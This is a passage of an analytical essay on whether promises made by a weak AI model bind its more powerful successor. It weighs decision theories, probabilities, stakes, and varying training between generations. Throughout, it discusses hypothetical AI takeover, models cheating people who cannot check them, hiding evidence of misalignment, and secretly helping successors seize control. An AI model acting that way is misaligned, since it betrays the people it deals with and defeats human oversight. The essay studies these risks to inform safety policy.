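A more direct remedy may be to give every attempt its group's average score and compare whole groups. With the copy dilemma's payoffs, a group's average equals its share of cooperators, so more cooperative groups would score higher. The signal would be noisier, because each attempt's score would also depend on what 15 others did.

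Whichever method a developer uses, they can test the repair by resuming the training that caused the shift and counting the steps until the model returns to CDT. If it takes ten steps instead of 70, the repair was superficial, and the next round of multi-agent training will probably undo it. Asking the original questions again is an easier test, but it would show only that the old answers had come back.

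## Judging whether a particular deal will be inherited

A company can use tests like these to measure how much a successor differs from its predecessor, but only once the successor exists. People usually have to accept or refuse a deal before then.

Suppose that CoCo-Q, the weak model in Redwood Research's scenario, proposes a deal of its own. The company is choosing between two designs for its next generation of models, one of which builds on CoCo-Q. CoCo-Q asks the company to choose that design, and promises in return that CoCo-R and later models will give people 5% of whatever they gain. The company agrees. Years later, CoCo-R controls enormous resources, nobody can force it to do anything, and it finds the promise in the company's records.

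### Four kinds of successor

If capable models have converged on an updateless theory that counts non-causal links, CoCo-R's decision will depend on whether the company would have picked the other design if CoCo-R were going to keep everything. The company could inspect only CoCo-Q. Suppose people are as trusting and unperceptive as in the earlier calculations, accepting 90% of the time if the model they inspect would pay in its successor's place and 80% of the time if it wouldn't. CoCo-R then has a reason to pay 5% only if there is at least a 72% probability that it and CoCo-Q are of the same kind.

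An ordinary EDT successor already knows that the company accepted, so it has a reason to honor the deal only if doing so is evidence about choices not yet made, such as those of later models. A CDT successor has a reason only if it still needs partners who are watching how it treats people.

The models' decision theories might also have diverged so much that nobody could have predicted CoCo-R's from CoCo-Q's. In that case, CoCo-R has no reason to honor the deal even if it turns out to be updateless, because nothing people learned about CoCo-Q was evidence about CoCo-R.

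| Capable models... | Reason to keep the deal | Reason to break it | What people would have to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| converge on an updateless theory | The company might have refused a successor that was going to cheat | The company would have accepted anyway | That CoCo-Q would pay in CoCo-R's place, and that CoCo-R decides as CoCo-Q does |
| converge on ordinary EDT | Paying is evidence that later models will keep CoCo-R's own deals | CoCo-R already knows that the company accepted | That CoCo-R regards its debt to people and later models' debts to it as the same kind of case |
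| converge on CDT | Partners it still needs might punish it for cheating | Paying causes nothing good if nobody can retaliate | That CoCo-R will still depend on someone when the debt falls due |
| drift apart | CoCo-R may happen to have a theory, or an early commitment, that favours paying | CoCo-Q's promise is no evidence of what CoCo-R will do | CoCo-R's own way of deciding, before it has any power |

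### Which probability matters most

The following probabilities are invented. They are useful only for comparing how much each one affects the result.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that capable models converge on an updateless theory, and a 20% chance of each of the other three cases. If CoCo-R is updateless, it has a 20% chance of finding that people's acceptance depended enough on its policy to justify paying 5%. In each of the other cases, it has a 5% chance of finding some reason of its own to pay. The chance that its decision theory leads it to pay is then 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 11%. If there is also a 10% chance that CoCo-R values keeping promises so much that it pays whatever its decision theory, the total chance that it pays is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11, or about 20%.

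| Estimate raised by ten percentage points | Chance that CoCo-R pays |
|---|---|
| None | 19.9% |
| Capable models converge on an updateless theory (40% to 50%) | 21.3% |
| People's acceptance depended enough on CoCo-R's policy (20% to 30%) | 23.5% |
| CoCo-R values keeping promises for its own sake (10% to 20%) | 28.8% |

Convergence has the smallest effect on the chance of payment. Even if capable models were certain to become updateless, that chance would rise only to 28%. If people's acceptance were certain to depend enough on CoCo-R's policy, and convergence stayed at 40%, the chance would be 49%.

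The ranking changes if people are good at predicting what models will do. If there is an 80% chance that their acceptance depended enough on CoCo-R's policy, a ten-point increase in convergence adds almost seven points to the result, slightly more than the same increase in promise-keeping. Learning whether decision theories converge is therefore most useful to people who can already predict a model's behavior, and of very little use to others.

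A 20% chance of receiving 5% is worth 1% of CoCo-R's gain on average. If people would otherwise have stayed in control, and building on CoCo-Q let CoCo-R take over, they have exchanged everything for an expected 1%. The deal looks better if the alternative is worse. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a lab whose reckless rival is two months from creating a superintelligence that would destroy humanity and the lab's own AI. An expected 1% is better than nothing, and the AI has strong reason to want a deal. But desperation doesn't make the promise any more likely to be kept, and it gives the lab a strong motive to overestimate that likelihood.

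### Would later successors return the favour?

CoCo-R will presumably have its own successor, CoCo-S. If CoCo-R makes deals that fall due in CoCo-S's time, it will want CoCo-S to honour them. If the two models decide alike, then CoCo-R keeping CoCo-Q's promise is evidence that CoCo-S will keep CoCo-R's promises.

This is the strongest remaining argument for inheritance. It doesn't require people to have been perceptive, and an ordinary EDT agent can accept it, because nobody knows yet what CoCo-S will do. Suppose CoCo-R values having its own deals honoured at 20% of its gain, and paying takes 5% of that gain. Paying is then worthwhile if it raises the probability that CoCo-S will honour those deals by more than 25 percentage points.

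Whether CoCo-R's treatment of people is evidence of how CoCo-S will treat CoCo-R depends on whether the two debts look alike to the models. *If Anyone Builds It* compares a capable AI to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics but cheats customers who can't tell whether a car works. Suppose CoCo-R and CoCo-S both follow the rule "keep deals with anyone able to check that I will". If CoCo-R can read CoCo-S's mind well enough, it can cheat people and still expect CoCo-S to be honest with it. In that case, how CoCo-R treats people is no evidence of how CoCo-S will treat it.

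CoCo-R may not be able to inspect CoCo-S as well as a mechanic inspects a car, though. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how AI systems could make believable commitments to one another, describes mutual transparency as especially implausible when one side is far more capable. If CoCo-S is as far ahead of CoCo-R as CoCo-R is of people, the salesman's rule will hurt CoCo-R too, which gives it a reason to prefer a rule that protects weaker parties. The argument is therefore strongest when each generation cannot protect itself from the next.

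It gets weaker if progress slows, or if models start designing their own successors. The same essay suggests that early advanced systems might be bad at making credible commitments and later rebuild themselves to be easier to read. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers AIs that deploy subagents bound to instructions others can audit. If CoCo-R can write instructions that CoCo-S has to follow, it can order CoCo-S to honour its deals and doesn't need to pay people 5% for evidence that CoCo-S will.

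CoCo-R may also doubt that it will have a successor outside its control. If it puts the chance of one at 50%, paying has to raise the probability that CoCo-S cooperates by 50 percentage points instead of 25. State pensions have a similar weakness. Workers support the retired partly because they expect the next generation to support them, and a generation that knew it was the last to pay in would lose that reason.

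Earlier deals cause trouble for an EDT agent whether they were kept or broken. Suppose CoCo-R starts out thinking its line of models is equally likely to be promise-keeping or promise-breaking, and that each model acts true to type 90% of the time. With no history, paying raises the probability that CoCo-S will keep its deals from 18% to 82%, a gap of 64 points. If one earlier model broke an inherited promise, the gap falls to 39 points. After two broken promises it is only 8 points, and CoCo-R should break the promise it inherited too.

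Two *kept* promises also reduce the gap to 8 points. CoCo-R is then so confident in its lineage that a single betrayal would barely change its forecast of what CoCo-S will do, so it keeps the money. An EDT agent would find the argument convincing only in the first few generations, before it had much evidence about how its lineage behaves. An updateless agent could avoid this by choosing a policy for all the generations as if deciding before any of them had acted.

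If CoCo-S could be expected to treat CoCo-R as CoCo-R treated people, even a CDT agent would have a reason to keep the deal. But CoCo-S would need a motive to carry out the reward or punishment. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) studies something similar in economics. Each player lives for two periods and is either honest or strategic, and a one-bit record of past conduct shapes what the next partner believes about them. Players consult the record because they want to know whom they are dealing with. CoCo-S would have little such reason, because once it has power over CoCo-R, it hardly matters to CoCo-S whether CoCo-R is honest. CoCo-R could also have edited the record.

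A strong correlation between the models also does not favour keeping deals in general. Keeping promises only to those who can check suits CoCo-R and CoCo-S better than keeping every promise, and the more alike the two models are, the more certain it is that every model in the line will refuse people who cannot check.

### The case that no superintelligence would pay

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a superintelligence to have either anything like human honour or a practical reason to keep its side of a deal, so they think people should refuse deals like CoCo-Q's.

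They regard honour as an accident of human evolution. A general distaste for cheating evolved more easily than a tendency to keep one's word only when reputation was at stake, because the benefits of a good reputation come in the distant future. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, would be unlikely to produce the same distaste. They concede that many rulers have rewarded foreign supporters generously, but human honour is also unreliable across large differences in power. Europeans, for example, broke some of their treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist.

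They allow that a weak AI might keep its deals, especially if training has taught it to talk like an honourable person. But they say we should think of such an AI as a different person from the superintelligence it becomes. Most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. Likewise, CoCo-Q might be completely sincere and still be unable to make promises that bind CoCo-R.

Their practical argument is that people can't tell whether an AI will keep its promises. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. A buyer who can't tell the difference should pay only if at least 80% of the cars on offer work. If the salesmen can see that the buyer knows nothing about cars, they will bring out the broken ones. An AI could offer people a tool for reading its mind, but they couldn't tell whether the tool was genuine.

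Agents that *can* read each other are in a much better position. If Anyone Builds It describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. PrudentBot also cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it, but it defects against certain "suckers". People are in the sucker's position if they would accept CoCo-Q's deal no matter what CoCo-R was going to do.

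This is a strong case against relying on large promises to people who know little about the models, but a weaker one for concluding that no successor would ever give anything in return.

One reply is to ask for less. This makes the condition for an updateless successor much easier to meet, although Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence wouldn't give up even a small quantity of resources. If people are as trusting and unperceptive as before but ask for only 0.1% of the gain, the probability that the two models are of the same kind has to be only about 50.4%, instead of 72%. People might not mind the smaller share much, since 0.1% of an astronomical gain could be enough for a very good future. But asking for less doesn't help with an EDT or CDT successor that has no reason to give people anything.

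### Successors that value their word

Another reply is that some AIs may value keeping promises for its own sake. *Honorable AI* proposes finding a human-level AI that would keep its promises even in extreme situations, making an agreement with it, and then letting it become powerful enough to take over. The AI would improve itself fairly carefully, so the model that kept the promise would be a more developed version of the one that made it. CoCo-R is a harder case because the company trains it and may not pass on the commitment to keeping promises.

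It would also be hard to recognise an honourable AI. Human-level agents might sincerely praise honour when they talk to each other, but mean only honour among agents like themselves. Their praise would then be little evidence of how they would treat people once people were far weaker than them.

*A very simple model of AI dealmaking* helps show how such a value would interact with the price. In the model, the chance that an AI complies with a deal depends on the sum of two terms. The first is how strongly human norms favour compliance. The second is what the AI gains or loses by complying, multiplied by how much it cares about results. A logistic function turns the sum into a probability, so a sum of 0 gives a 50% chance of compliance, +2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%.

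Suppose the norms contribute +3 and each 1% of the gain that CoCo-R gives up contributes −1. CoCo-R then has an 88% chance of keeping a deal that sacrifices 1% of the gain, and a 12% chance of keeping one that sacrifices 5%. A small sacrifice and a moderate attachment to promises can therefore be enough together, though neither might be enough alone. But if a more capable model gives results five times as much weight, its chance of keeping the 1% deal also falls to 12%. Yudkowsky and Soares predict roughly this weakening of an AI's honourable habits as it becomes superintelligent.

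It's doubtful that present-day models have a habit of keeping their word in the first place. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine frontier models publicly announce a move in one-round games and then choose privately. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios, and most of them showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise. The figure includes departures that left the other players better off, so it overstates how often the models cheated.

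Models can also lose track of a promise or let the wrong person cancel it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested agents in group chats. Without special instructions, Llama dropped a promise in 64% of runs where nobody had cancelled it, and gpt-6-luna did so in 36%. Two models in the Qwen family had nearly opposite faults. The smaller one carried out a promise 69% of the time after the person it was made to had released the model from it. The larger one never did that, but 64% of the time it dropped a promise on the word of someone with no right to cancel it, compared with 18% for the smaller one. If such closely related models treat promises so differently, CoCo-R could fail to pay without deciding to cheat, because someone in the company told it not to pay.

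Another defect in CoCo-Q's promise is that it commits a model that doesn't exist yet to act. Unless CoCo-Q can influence that model's training, it is closer to forecasting the act than promising it. Philosophers of language have long treated a promise as defective if the speaker can't perform the act. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise things they can't deliver, for example because they won't be running when the time comes.

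### Giving the AI a stake

Redwood Research expects an early AI to stick to a deal partly because the deal gives it "equity in a future where humans are in control". If its reward will come from a fund that would pay out only in a human-run world, the AI would lose the reward if somebody else's AI took over.

That gives CoCo-Q a motive, but the fund serves CoCo-Q's interests, and CoCo-R may have other goals. The company could set aside a separate stake for CoCo-R. If CoCo-R values resources in proportion to their amount, a guaranteed 5% is worth more to it than a rebellion with less than a 5% chance of winning everything. The stake would discourage CoCo-R from rebelling while it was weak, but it wouldn't make CoCo-R pay a debt after it had won.

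People could collect the debt sooner. CoCo-R might owe 5% of each year's gains, and people would grant it more power only after the latest payment had arrived. Even a CDT agent would then have a reason to make every payment except the final one. CoCo-R would stop paying as soon as it no longer needed anything from people, just as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma are tempted to defect in the final round if they know which round that is.

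A stake works much better with AIs that want only limited resources. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* considers AIs that would be almost fully satisfied with a millionth of the universe's resources. They would probably get that much in most futures that people control, since it would be enough for one person in a thousand to give them a thousandth of their share. Such an AI has little reason to take over. If it did take over, it would lose almost nothing by handing over 5%, so even a slight regard for promises might be enough to make it do so.

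### Deals that need no inheritance

People can also avoid relying on CoCo-R at all. The taxonomy of barriers to trade with early misaligned AIs compares three things people might buy from a model like CoCo-Q. Evidence that the model is misaligned can come from one instance in one conversation, and people can usually check it quickly. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* gives the example of an innocent-looking prompt that reliably makes other copies of the model misbehave badly. Useful work could be more valuable, but it is often harder to check and may need many instances to cooperate. A promise not to take over needs almost every instance to cooperate for a long time. The taxonomy gives it the lowest value because people would have to discount it so heavily.

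The company should discount CoCo-Q's 5% promise even more. It would do better to ask for something it can collect before it chooses a design, such as proof of what CoCo-Q has been hiding. If it also wants safety research it can't check, it could buy a month of honest work, use the results to train a replacement, and stop depending on CoCo-Q. But CoCo-Q's evidence might not be alarming enough to change anyone's mind, and if progress is very fast, there may be little time between the first model worth paying and the first one too powerful to pay off.

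The other way to avoid inheritance is for CoCo-Q to do its part now and for people to owe it a share of the future. This offer may attract an AI that otherwise has nothing to gain by cooperating. The law professor Peter Salib told Transformer, "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one."

An AI will discount people's promises too. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* gives an example in which people sincerely offer half of all future resources. There is a 50% chance that they follow through, which the AI halves because it can't fully trust what it sees. The offer is worth 12.5% of future resources to the AI, enough to outweigh a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success. On the same assumptions, an offer of 5% is worth 1.25%, which would be far too little for CoCo-R but is slightly more than the 1% chance of significant control that Redwood Research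 treats as the most an early model could expect.

The main task is making the offer believable. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that companies should never deceive AIs about deals, should choose a phrase that they use only when telling the truth, and should compensate any AI that harms its own interests by helping people. Compensation requires saving the model's weights, and ideally its prompts, so that later investigators can work out what it is owed. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* recommends adopting a policy early, because later models' training data could then include a long public record of it.

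People who pay later also inherit a deal. The managers or governments of the 2040s may feel no more bound by a promise from 2028 than CoCo-R does. Courts, trustees and money in escrow can hold them to it, but none of these would work on a superintelligence. Even so, the benefit may be modest. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* roughly estimates that a company promising 10% of its equity to AIs might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about 0.1 percentage points, or 1% of the current risk.

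### Changing the training between generations

Varying the training between generations, as Redwood Research suggests, would make CoCo-R less likely to share CoCo-Q's goals, so CoCo-Q would have less to gain by secretly helping it. A company might rewrite the documents that shape a model's character, reorder its training environments or move to a different design. Small changes cost little, but large ones are expensive and could introduce problems that the company's safety team has never seen.

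Suppose CoCo-Q estimates that CoCo-R has a 50% chance of taking over and, if it does, a 2% chance of acting on CoCo-Q's goals. Helping CoCo-R is then worth up to 1% of the future to CoCo-Q. If CoCo-Q values a human promise at a quarter of what is promised, people have to offer it 4% of the future to match that. If varied training reduces the 2% chance to 0.5%, they have to offer only 1%.

The same policy could ruin the inherited deal. If it lowers the probability that the two models are of the same kind from 80% to 60%, an updateless CoCo-R will no longer give up the 5%, because doing so requires a probability of at least 72%.

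In principle, a company could vary the models' goals and leave their decision procedures alone. CoCo-R would then be less likely to want what CoCo-Q wants, but it might still reason the same way about past help and reward CoCo-Q for its secret help. Kimi's training also suggests that it would be hard to change the goals without affecting the decision procedures, since rewards for moves in small games changed its opinions about decision theory.

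A company that buys only what it can check soon, or that pays later itself, loses nothing if new models stop resembling their predecessors, so it can vary the training as much as safety and cost allow. CoCo-Q's offer would take that freedom away because the company would have to agree to build CoCo-R on CoCo-Q. That would make CoCo-R more likely to keep the promise, but it would also give CoCo-Q more reason to help CoCo-R take over.
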